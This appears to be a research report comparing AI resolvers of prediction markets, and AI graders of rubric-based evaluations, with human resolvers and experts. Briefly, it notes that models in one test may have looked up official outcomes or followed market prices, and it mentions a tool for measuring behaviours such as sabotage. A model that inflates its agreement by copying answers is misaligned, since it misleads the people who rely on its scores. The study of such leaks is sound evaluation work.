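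The effort setting can also affect how a model applies a rule. Most of the reasoning models tested, including GPT-5.5, applied rules in much the same way at every effort level. But for Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of violating the text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, on a scale where 1 would mean that the text alone decided every case. Someone who raised the effort to get better research might also get a resolver that gives slightly more weight to a rule's purpose.

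When a resolver is run three times, the runs can easily agree on a case that would divide people. People's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the four original models, even though the researchers had tuned the models' randomness to imitate human variation.

### Judges, sympathy and discretion

The best-known experiment on AI judges seems at first to contradict this picture. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the description made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled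 the model. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rules alone.

The two studies are compatible because a judge can set aside sympathy for a defendant and still consider a rule's purpose, which helps explain what the rule means. GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its judgments changed with the reason for banning dogs but not with how sympathetic the defendant was.

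Newer models look even more consistent. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described an experiment on which state's law should apply to a case. Human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made legal or factual errors, whereas the models applied the law without a mistake, whether it was a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. Mistakes are harder to identify under a standard, though, because a judge who departs from the surface reading may be using discretion that the standard allows. "Suit" works more like a standard than a rule, so perfect consistency on a question about it would not prove that the answer was right.

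### Whether a prompt can choose the reading

If models have a default way of reading, the person who runs the resolver might hope to override it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of this. Three annotators with legal training labelled 220 US Supreme Court opinions on fourteen contrasts between legal philosophies, and any two of them agreed 69% of the time. Frontier models agreed with the annotators about as often, so they can evidently recognise different ways of reading the law.

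Applying a justice's philosophy on request was harder for the models. Ten models received a profile of an unnamed justice's philosophy, compiled from models' labels of that justice's earlier opinions, and were asked how the justice would decide a new case. Each of the 110 test cases appeared once for the justice who wrote the Court's opinion and once for the justice who wrote the dissent, so a model that ignored the profile would get half right. With the profile, the models averaged 62%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%.

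Without a profile, the models sided with the Court 91% of the time. Adding the profile raised their accuracy on dissenting justices from 9% to 41%, a large gain, but they were still wrong more often than not. The models may have memorized the real rulings, all issued by June 2025, and a summary in fourteen numbers may leave out what moved a particular justice. Even so, an instruction such as "read this question purposively" would probably change a resolver's verdicts without reliably producing the ones a purposive person would reach.

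Changing the model can matter more than changing the prompt. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports 158,388 decisions in which five models advised whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could be fully compensated. All five correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would pay, but GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate by 24 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left GPT-5 unchanged. Rizner works for a legal software company, and the task was to give advice, not to interpret a text. Still, the results clearly show that models can agree on the facts and the arithmetic and reach opposite conclusions. Coan and Surden (2025) worry about how neutral and objective a model's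 legal analysis can seem, and a user who saw only GPT-5's answers could not tell that another model gave different advice.

### From legal cases to forecasting questions

The finding about letter and purpose should carry over fairly well to forecasting questions. A late website and a well-behaved guide dog raise the same difficulty, because in both cases following the words defeats their purpose. If models give the text about twice as much weight as the purpose, many would probably choose November 13 even without an instruction to be literal. The same problem arises with rubrics. A criterion might say that an answer must clearly advise seeing a doctor if a child's fever lasts more than three days. An answer that says to visit a clinic on the fourth day serves the purpose, but a grader that requires the word "doctor" would mark it wrong.

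In the dog experiment, however, participants learned the rule's purpose from the scenario, whereas question writers seldom state the purpose of their questions. A resolver of the suit market would have had to guess whether the author cared about military clothing, formal dress or something else. Two resolvers could both interpret the question according to its purpose and still disagree.

The legal experiments also give the models the facts, so they are a poor guide to the Venezuela question, where the resolver had to decide whether to believe the government. They provide almost no evidence about when a model will follow the consensus of reporting over an official source. They also don't show when a model would annul a question. People in the insurance survey could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between covered and not covered. A court generally has to rule for somebody,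 but a forecasting platform can annul a question, which Bosse and colleagues' agents were already reluctant to do.

Even the standard of correctness differs. Ordinary meaning is what the general public would understand, but people with a stake in a forecasting question have usually read its rules, and perhaps weeks of comments under it, so they may have understood "suit" more narrowly or more broadly than the public did. Forecasting questions also have no close equivalent to a sympathetic defendant. A resolver might still favour one side in a contested election, and the finding that sympathy for a war crimes defendant did not affect GPT-4o's decisions is only weak evidence against this.

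The canons of legal interpretation, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes, transfer more directly. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts them into instructions for a model. One canon treats a specific provision as a refinement of a general one, or an exception to it. In the shutdown case, it favours the OPM website over the general question of when the shutdown ended, so the answer is November 13. Another canon is to interpret the text as a whole, but a model cannot get a definition of "suit" from either one.

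### Predictability against intent

People who prefer literal reading usually appeal to predictability, since forecasters can study the text before they commit but can't study a judgment nobody has made yet. Coan and Surden point out that legal formalists have hoped to make law clearer and more predictable in the same way since at least Jeremy Bentham's time. Hall's article for a16z crypto goes further and argues that an AI judge needs to be predictable, not perfect. If traders know which model will decide, they can allow for its tendencies, which is one reason to name the model in advance. A literal rule also gives a resolver who has money on the outcome less room to bias the decision.

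The argument against the literal rule is that it may produce a forecast of something nobody cared about. Suppose a trader gives a 90% chance that the president will sign the bill on November 12, and a 60% chance that OPM will then update its website the same day. Under the literal rule, the right price for November 12 is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. A newspaper reader who took that price as the chance of the shutdown ending on the 12th would be badly misled. In a forecasting benchmark, the same rule would reward noticing the wording about the website, which is a useful skill but not the one the benchmark is meant to measure.

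Purposive reading adds a different kind of noise. If everyone knew what Zelensky would wear, but thought the resolver was equally likely to call it a suit or not, the price would be 50% and an outsider could learn nothing about his clothes from it. Posner objects that formalist judges resemble law students and lack the judgment people want from a court. His objection is weaker here, because forecasters in a market on a shutdown don't need mercy from the resolver, but do need to know beforehand how it will read the question.

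Literal reading made the shutdown question's resolution predictable, at least for traders who read the rules closely. It couldn't do the same for the suit question, because a literal resolver still had to choose a definition, and traders could predict that choice no better than they could predict a purposive resolver's view of what the author meant. The argument for literalism is therefore strongest where the words are precise, but there the question's author can often remove the conflict between the two readings easily. One more sentence in the shutdown rules, giving the date of the signing priority over a late website update, would have made the literal answer November 12 as well.

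## Agreement with human resolvers on forecasting questions

The legal experiments supplied the facts and tested only how a model interprets text. With past prediction markets, the model has to find the evidence as well as apply the rules, and researchers can compare its answer with the official resolution. Published agreement rates on these markets range from 71% to more than 99%. Much of that spread reflects which questions each study chose and what it counted as a match.

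### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose a human resolver has ruled on 200 questions, 140 of them NO and 60 YES. A program that always prints NO agrees with the human 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce if each resolver kept its own mix of YES and NO but handed out the verdicts at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

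Kappa is 1 when two resolvers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If a human resolves 70% of questions NO, a program that always answers NO would agree with the human on 70% of them. The agreement expected by chance is also 70%, so the program's kappa is 0.

Now suppose a model differs from the human on ten questions, five in each direction. It agrees on 95% and, like the human, rules NO 70% of the time. By chance, both would say NO on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and YES on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which makes 58%:

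(0.95 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.88

The more one answer dominates, the less a given agreement rate is worth. This table assumes that both resolvers rule NO equally often:

| Agreement rate | Kappa if 50% are NO | Kappa if 70% are NO | Kappa if 90% are NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

It is quite possible for 90% of the questions in a set to resolve NO. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) explains that when a Polymarket market has several possible winners, each gets its own true-or-false condition, and only one can be true. In an election with ten candidates, a resolver that always answers NO would reach 90% agreement.

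A study can also address the problem by reporting agreement separately for questions that people resolved YES and those they resolved NO. In the example, the model matches 55 of the 60 YES verdicts and 135 of the 140 NO verdicts, while the program matches none of the YES verdicts. The studies by Chainlink Labs, UMA, and Wen and colleagues report neither kappa nor the split between YES and NO needed to calculate it.

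### Two tests on ordinary markets

In March 2025, Chainlink Labs, whose oracle network supplies data to programs on blockchains, published a test of a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025, *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*). The system rewrites the market's question with explicit dates, collects the full text of web pages that a search service cites, and reasons from those pages to an outcome. It matched the official result for 89.3% of 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trades.

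The system matched 99.7% of sports outcomes, but only 85.0% of cryptocurrency outcomes and 84.3% of political ones. It did best when an official source announced a clear result, such as the winner of an American football game. It struggled to count events over a period, such as Elon Musk's tweets about Dogecoin in March, and to work out whether an interest rate rise came before or after a GDP report. Vass and colleagues found that rewriting questions with explicit dates helped. They also point out that news articles rarely count words or record the exact order of events, because few readers want that detail.

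It is hard to say how good 89.3% agreement is without knowing the share of NO outcomes. If 59% of the outcomes were NO, as in Kota's set of markets, kappa would be about 0.78. If 90% were NO, kappa would be about 0.41, and always answering NO would have done slightly better than GPT-4o.

UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot has several accuracy figures in circulation. UMA (2025) announced the experiment on June 3, after the bot had processed more than 3,000 markets, and UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) went over the results again on June 30. The figures differ mainly because they cover different questions:

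| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 60% | An earlier prototype, from roughly mid-2024 |
| About 78% | All markets |
| "Upwards of 90%" | The announcement's headline claim, with no set of markets specified |
| About 95% | YES and NO only, leaving out "50-50" and "Too Early" |
| 99.3% | Sports and asset prices |
| 72% | Markets on how often someone says a word, leaving out "Too Early" |

Kota's figure of about 90% probably comes from the headline claim. Leaving out only the markets officially resolved as "50-50" or "Too Early" can't explain the gap between 78% and 95%. Those markets would have to make up at least 18% of the total to pull the average down to 78%, but people disputed fewer than 2% of proposals, and almost all the others went through as proposed.

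UMA attributes the gap to caution, because the bot avoids any statement it cannot fully defend. So most of the cases left out were probably ones where the bot answered "Too Early" and people had already settled on YES or NO. If so, the bot gave a definite answer on about 82% of markets (0.78 / 0.95) and matched the official outcome on 95% of those. A resolver that can try again later loses little by waiting, so the 95% is a reasonable guide to the accuracy of the answers it would have proposed. However, the result isn't entirely independent, because the bot checks its answers against the market price.

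### The human benchmark

UMA compares the bot with a "remarkable" human record of 98.2%. The human figure is the share of proposals that nobody disputed, whereas the bot's figures measure how often it matched the final outcome. A wrong human proposal would count towards the 98.2% if nobody noticed the error.

UMA's later figures for proposers are more suitable for this comparison. The accounts that qualified for Polymarket's list made 96% of all proposals and were 99.7% accurate, while the others were 85.8% accurate, which gives a weighted average of about 99.1%. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, examined Polymarket's blockchain records from September to November 2025, after the list took effect, and found that first proposals matched the settled outcome in 99.8% to 99.9% of the cases that could be compared.

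Nechepurenko warns against reading this as accuracy. A proposal becomes the official outcome unless somebody objects, so an undisputed proposer is compared with their own answer, whereas the bot had to match somebody else's. If the bot had proposed first and nobody had objected, some of its mismatched answers would have become official outcomes and counted as correct.

The benchmark may not be entirely human either. One address made 45% of the 27,378 proposals that Nechepurenko counted for November 2025, or more than 400 a day. The records don't show who controls an address, but that pace would be hard to sustain without software. According to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025), the first proposers on the list included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. A model tested against them on a football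 score is therefore being compared with experienced specialists who may have the same data feeds.

### Five models on disputed markets

Results on ordinary markets are weak evidence of how well models handle ambiguity, because people dispute so few of these markets. At UMA's dispute rate of 1.3%, a sample of 1,660 would contain about 22 disputed markets, and getting all of them wrong would have lowered GPT-4o's score by only about 1.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues tested models only on markets where somebody had objected to a proposed outcome.

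Polymarket's records, downloaded on October 27, 2025, included 140,582 markets. Of these, 558 were disputed, and 259 of the disputed markets had reached a final resolution. Five models with web search received the official rules and had to infer the correct outcome using only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreed with the final outcome | Same answer in all three runs |
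|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.6%) | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.2%) | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 228 (88.0%) | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.4%) | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 (71.4%) | 86.1% |

The top three models are too close to rank. They differ by only four markets out of 259, and given sampling error alone, DeepSeek's true rate could be from about 85% to 93%. The gap between these three and the two OpenAI models is much too large to be due to chance.

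A model's consistency across repeated runs was a poor guide to its agreement with the official result. GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer each time far more often than the ordinary GPT-4o, but matched the official result less often. On most of the markets where it differed from that result, it must have given the same answer in every run.

Wen and colleagues write that even the weakest models beat chance by a wide margin, but that depends on what share of the 259 markets resolved NO, which is not reported. If the share was 70%, always answering NO would have scored 70%, close to GPT-4o Search Preview's 71.4%. DeepSeek's kappa would still be a respectable 0.75.

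### Whether the models could look up the answer

The prompt included an instruction to use only earlier information, but Wen and colleagues describe no filter that enforced it. The models searched the live web after these markets had closed, so a search for a market's title could return Polymarket's own page with the result, or a news story about angry traders. FABench uses a separate model to screen every page for this kind of leak.

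Nobody knows how much this affected the results. The leak can't have been complete, since the best model still disagreed with the official outcome on 27 markets. GPT-4o Search Preview, which OpenAI built for searching, came last, so web access clearly wasn't enough for every model to find the answer. But some of the 89.6% agreement could come from models looking up the official outcome instead of judging the question themselves, and rerunning the test on saved pages would show how much.

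Even with a strict cut-off, the model would have had access to the market price and the public arguments about the dispute. Shortly before a decision, the price reflects how traders expect the question to resolve. A model that follows the price is forecasting how other people will rule, and it could reach a high agreement rate without understanding the criteria.

### What the disputes were about

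A question can be disputed without anyone finding it ambiguous. Suppose someone proposes NO on the Port Ellery tram on June 20 because no trams are running yet. Another trader correctly objects that ten days remain. The line opens on June 24, somebody proposes YES, and nobody objects. The market's record shows a dispute, but the question is easy for a model to resolve in October.

Cases like this are very common. UMA reported in June 2025 that more than 80% of disputes were about timing. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found a lower but still large share. Voters ruled 53.9% of the proposals too early, 24.8% YES, 19.3% NO and 2.0% unknown. Wen and colleagues do not separate disputes about timing from disputes about meaning.

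DeepSeek's overall match rate of almost 90% is compatible with poor performance on questions that really are ambiguous. Suppose it matched the outcome on 99% of the markets where the dispute was only about timing. If these were 54% of the 259, it would have matched about 79% of the rest. If they were 80%, it would have matched only about 52% of the rest, roughly the rate expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. The 99% is a guess, so the true match rate on the rest could lie outside this range.

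The makeup of the disputes also helps explain why models predicted them little or no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues asked four models to predict from a market's rules and dates whether anyone would dispute it. The test had 549 disputed markets and 549 others, so guessing would get about 50% right. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with 57.0%. It flagged 295 markets, of which 186 had been disputed, and missed the other 363 disputed markets. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 54.1%, Qwen Max 47.3% and GPT-4o 40.0%.

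Wen and colleagues conclude that unclear wording is not decisive in disputes, which they attribute mostly to changing facts and conflicting reports. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because if most disputes start when a proposer hurries, a model can't tell from the rules which markets will be disputed, however well it spots vague terms. A fairer test would ask the models to predict only disputes about meaning, which someone would first have to label.

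### Who made the official decision

Wen and colleagues wanted to test whether models could replace UMA's token holders, but the token holders may not have decided the outcome in many of the 259 markets. Under Polymarket's rules, they vote only after a second dispute, and the typical history the paper gives, "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved", includes only one.

PolymarketGuide's *The Resolution Process* explains that in such cases token holders may still vote on the first proposal and find it too early after an unchallenged second proposal has already resolved the question. These votes don't affect the market, and they would account for many of the "too early" votes that Liu and colleagues counted.

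Nechepurenko's census contains 1,604 disputes up to the end of November 2025, and only 253 of them were against a proposal made after an earlier reset. Fewer than one in five disputed questions therefore seem to have been disputed again. If the sample of 259 was similar, the models were mostly matching a second proposer's answer that nobody had challenged.

### When the official outcome is wrong

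In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues recount that someone proposed resolving it YES although no qualifying agreement existed, that others challenged the proposal, and that the market still resolved YES. Less than three months later, UMA wrote that its voters "always converge on the truth" when a prediction market needs a vote. A model that correctly answered NO to the Ukraine question would be marked wrong in any test scored against UMA's resolutions.

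Voters can make honest mistakes, but they can also have incentives to rule incorrectly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes in late 2025 and that the top 13 held more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some of the token holders ruling on disputes also had positions in the same markets. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

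Liu and colleagues estimated how often manipulating the vote could be profitable by comparing the money at stake in 3,029 challenged markets with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. The possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens in 24 markets, less than 1% of the total. An attack might have been profitable in these markets, but the estimate doesn't show that any took place. Corrupt votes alone would therefore hardly change an agreement rate, though they would matter a great deal to traders in the affected markets.

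Sometimes the format rules out a correct outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, in which Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both winners but the market could mark only one of them as true. In other cases nobody can say which outcome is correct. Liu and colleagues mention a market on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by a deadline. The company sold before the deadline but disclosed the sale after it, and the market's rules left room to argue about whether the sale counted. Liu and colleagues accept that it makes no sense to punish voters for departing from the "correct" answer in such markets, and the same reasoning applies to marking a model wrong.

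Errors in the official outcomes can push a model's agreement rate either way. If two resolvers are each right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only 90.5%:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

A model that scores 90% could thus be considerably more accurate than its score indicates. But if the model and the voters rely on the same mistaken news story, they will agree and both be wrong. The agreement rate alone does not show whether either has happened.

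### Routine and contested questions compared

Two of the studies tested GPT-4o, which allows a nearly direct comparison. It matched 89.3% of outcomes in Chainlink's high-volume markets and 78.4% in the disputed ones. The two systems searched in different ways, so the disputes may not explain the whole eleven-point drop. The drop probably understates the difficulty of ambiguous questions, since many of the disputed markets had only a timing problem.

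In early 2025, models already agreed with human resolvers on more than 99% of sports questions, which are among the most routine. Bosse and colleagues found about 95% agreement on questions they had filtered for clarity, and this result is better supported because an expert resolved the sample by hand. No similar figure exists for ambiguous markets.

All of these results come from older models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the newest model in the disputed-market test dates from September 2025. UMA's bot went from about 60% to 78% in roughly a year, which suggests how quickly such numbers can change. UMA credits better search tools as well as better models. Newer systems should be better at finding a transcript and counting the words in it, a task that held the bot to 72%.

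Few tests have used 2026 models. Kota's May 2026 experiment examines how several models resolve questions together, and for single models Kota cites the 2025 Chainlink and Truth Bot figures. Nobody appears to have repeated the disputed-market test with a newer model. Results from the same 259 markets would also be harder to interpret, because the outcomes have been public for longer and may be in the newer model's training data.

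### What an expert panel would add

An independent panel would give researchers a reference that does not depend on who held tokens or who proposed first. Several experts with no stake in the market would each receive the rules and a fixed set of documents, with the price and the official outcome removed. They would rule separately, choosing YES, NO, "Too Early" or annulment, and say whether the difficulty lay in the timing, the facts or the wording. The models would get the same documents.

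Separate rulings show how far experts agree with each other. If they all rule NO on a question and the model resolves it YES, the model is probably wrong, even if UMA's voters also chose YES. If the experts split evenly, the question has no clear answer, and a better test is whether the model identifies it as open. The legal annotators who labelled Supreme Court opinions agreed with each other only 69% of the time. If experts on contested markets agreed no more often than that, a model that matched the official outcome 90% of the time would agree with the platform more than the experts agreed with each other.

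The panel needs to see the 27 markets on which DeepSeek differed from the official outcome and a random sample of the other 232. Showing it only the 27 would cost less and could reveal cases where the model was right and the platform wrong, but it would miss every mistake that the model and the platform shared. At the 13 minutes that Bosse and colleagues measured for a careful manual resolution, three experts could rule on all 259 markets in about 170 hours of combined work. Contested questions would take longer, but the cost would be small compared with the $972 million that traders had put through Polymarket's disputed markets.

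Experts would still need to know whether to follow the letter of the rules or their purpose. Without that instruction, one might rule NO on the Strategy market because the company announced the sale too late, while another might rule YES because the sale itself was in time. Researchers could ask experts for a ruling under each reading. They could then tell whether a model had misread the evidence or had interpreted the question differently from the platform.

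## Agreement with human graders on evaluation questions

Unlike disputed markets, rubric-graded evaluations often have an independent expert panel. Researchers ask physicians or other professionals to apply a rubric to a set of answers, then check how often a model grader gives the same verdicts. On criteria that call for judgment, models now agree with experts roughly as often as experts agree with each other, though how reassuring this is depends on why the experts disagree.

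### From one criterion to a total score

Much of this work follows HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. HealthBench pairs health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Meeting a criterion adds points if it describes something the answer should contain and subtracts points if it describes an error or a danger. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 of these conversations to Japan and keeps the same scoring.

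Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and a model answers: "Give her paracetamol at the dose on the packet. Go to hospital at once if she is hard to wake or struggling to breathe. If the fever is still there after three days, it might be worth ringing your doctor." An invented rubric for this answer has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days | +9 | Met | 9 |
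| Names warning signs that need emergency care | +6 | Met | 6 |
| Asks how old the child is | +5 | Not met | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Not met | 0 |

The score is the sum of the points counted, divided by the sum of the positive points on offer:

(9 + 6) / (9 + 6 + 5) = 0.75

Aspirin can be dangerous for children, so "not met" is the good verdict on the last criterion. An answer that recommended aspirin would have scored 7/20, or 0.35. The first criterion is debatable, because "it might be worth ringing" is hardly clear advice to see a doctor. A grader who marked that criterion "not met" would give the answer 6/20, or 0.30. One verdict usually matters less in HealthBench itself, because its rubrics have about 13 criteria and a model's overall score is an average over many conversations.

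*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers. Its rubrics are trees that split each paper's contributions into smaller and smaller requirements. An expert could check each of the 8,316 smallest requirements in under 15 minutes. The grader passes or fails only these, and every branch above them gets the weighted average of the parts below it. If an agent writes the right code (weight 2) but fails to reproduce the result (weight 1), that branch scores 0.67. If that branch carries half of the paper's weight and the other half scores 0.40, the total is 0.53.

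A grader can apply a criterion faithfully and still produce a bad score if the criterion is wrong. In one of Hisada and colleagues' cases, a user in Japan has chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 says to call 119 for an ambulance. The answer scored 0.51 on the machine-translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 on the version that physicians had adapted to Japan. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated criterion on emergency calls and 48 met the adapted one. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't mention 119, so they lost nine points under a literal reading, even though their advice seems to serve the criterion's purpose.

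Hisada and colleagues also found faults in the original HealthBench rubrics that a better grader would not have fixed. One rubric deducted eight points for desirable first aid, and another both awarded seven points and deducted ten for stopping the same medication.

### How often graders match experts

Many of these studies report F1 instead of the agreement rate. The F1 for "met" combines precision, the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that match the expert's, and recall, the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met". Like kappa, macro-F1 gives little credit for repeating the more common verdict. If 70% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" has an agreement rate of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

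HealthBench includes the largest collection of physician verdicts on its original rubrics, with 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 answers. They cover 34 criteria that recur across conversations. Arora and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against the individual physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeats the test on a sample of 3,000 rows and gets 0.707, so the figure is at least reproducible.

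Hisada and colleagues tested newer graders. Pairs of physicians judged one answer in each of 77 conversations, and a group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. This produced 997 final verdicts. Of nine grader configurations, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model of modest size, had the highest F1 at 0.851, and GPT-6.1-Sol had the lowest at 0.795. The physicians' F1 against each other was 0.756.

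*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, includes an even larger comparison. Two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, graded the same answers from 11 models, giving 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Macro-F1 averaged 0.772 between the two groups and 0.759 between GPT-5.1 and each group.

Outside medicine, professionals in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared unlabelled pieces of work, such as reports and slide decks, on 220 tasks. Each comparison averaged over an hour. The paper's automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Picking at random would give about 50% agreement, so the grader exceeded chance by roughly three-quarters as much as the experts did. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

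*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares percentage scores on business cases, where experts' scores were within ten points of each other less than half the time. *MKA* (2026) instead uses rubrics of factual checks, such as whether a computed value is within a stated tolerance, and three human raters were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria.

| Study | What the graders judged | Measure | Model and expert | Expert and expert |
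|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues | Health advice, Japan | F1 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Clinical answers, China | Macro-F1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Pairs of professional work products | Agreement rate | 66% | 71% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Business cases | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *MKA* | Factual checks on professional tasks | Agreement rate | 96.2% | 99.8% |

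Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench replication attempt, so Starace and colleagues built a model judge and tested it on JudgeEval, a set of five attempts that experts had graded by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 at about $66 per attempt, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for random guessing. Each attempt supplies many verdicts, but one error in interpreting a codebase may make many of them wrong, so five attempts are weak evidence for o3-mini's score.

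*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a behaviour such as sabotage. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour. The team labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared these labels with the scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human labels (Spearman correlation of 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75).

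Spearman correlation measures whether two graders put the transcripts in the same order. A judge that scored every transcript one point higher than a person did would still have a nearly perfect correlation with that person, but it would push every 6 over the threshold. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands as well, and found that Opus and the human labels matched best in the low and high bands. They traced the few large disagreements to causes such as transcripts full of jargon and different interpretations of borderline behaviour. They had also refined the judge's prompt by studying the failures of these two Claude models, which probably helped both.

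### Why human disagreement limits the comparison

In Hisada and colleagues' test, all nine graders scored higher than the physicians did against each other. This does not show that the models graded better than physicians. The models' figures come from a comparison with the settled verdicts, while the physicians' figure compares one individual with another. When two physicians disagree about a "met" or "not met" criterion, one of them must match the settled verdict. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they shared, so if the final review changed nothing they had agreed on, the average physician matched the settled verdict at this rate:

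0.756 + 0.244 / 2 = 0.878

F1 and agreement rates are not strictly comparable, but the best model's score of 0.851 suggests it was close to an average physician rather than nearly ten points ahead. This comparison favours the physicians, since their own verdicts helped determine the settled ones. ClinConsensus compared GPT-5.1 with each group's own verdicts instead of settled ones. The model scored 0.759, slightly below the 0.772 that the groups scored against each other.

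A model grader can still agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other, because individual quirks cancel out in an average. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three people with legal training scored 20 statements and gave the same score on only three. Yet the model grader's ranking of 59 statements was close to the ranking by average human score, with a Kendall's tau of 0.718, where 1 means an identical order. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. Its macro-F1 against the two ClinConsensus groups averaged 0.826, higher than the groups' 0.772 against each other, probably because it had learned what a typical physician would say. The test answers came from models absent from its training data, though it may have seen the same criteria applied to other answers.

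Disagreement between experts also makes good graders hard to tell apart. If each expert is right on 86% of criteria and their mistakes are unrelated, two experts will agree about 76% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with either expert only 86% of the time, and every disagreement would be the expert's mistake. A grader that was right on 95% of criteria, with mistakes also unrelated to the expert's, would agree with the expert 82% of the time. A study that used one expert's verdicts as the truth would need a large sample to tell these two graders apart, and could not show that one of them was perfect.

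For the same reason, similar gaps between a grader's agreement rate and the human rate can mean different things. The *MKA* grader was 3.6 points below the human raters, and the GDPval grader was five points below the experts. People applying *MKA*'s rubrics disagreed on only 0.2% of verdicts, so almost all of the grader's 3.8% disagreement must be its own mistakes. The GDPval grader disagreed with experts 34% of the time, but much of that could be like the disagreement among experts themselves.

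Experts also disagree more about some answers than others. In ClinConsensus, macro-F1 between the two groups was 0.837 on answers from DeepSeek V3.2 but 0.715 on those from Claude Opus 4.6. The hard cases were often broadly plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Physicians' verdicts are a weaker check on a grader for these answers, even though reliable grading matters most there.

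### When two verdicts are defensible

The calculations so far assume that each criterion has one correct verdict and that some experts get it wrong. That assumption may be false for the fever answer. One physician could reasonably say that "it might be worth ringing your doctor" meets the criterion, and another that it is too weak. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies still make each rater pick one verdict, and the choice can depend on a habit, such as refusing credit when in doubt, that has little to do with how well the rater understood the answer.

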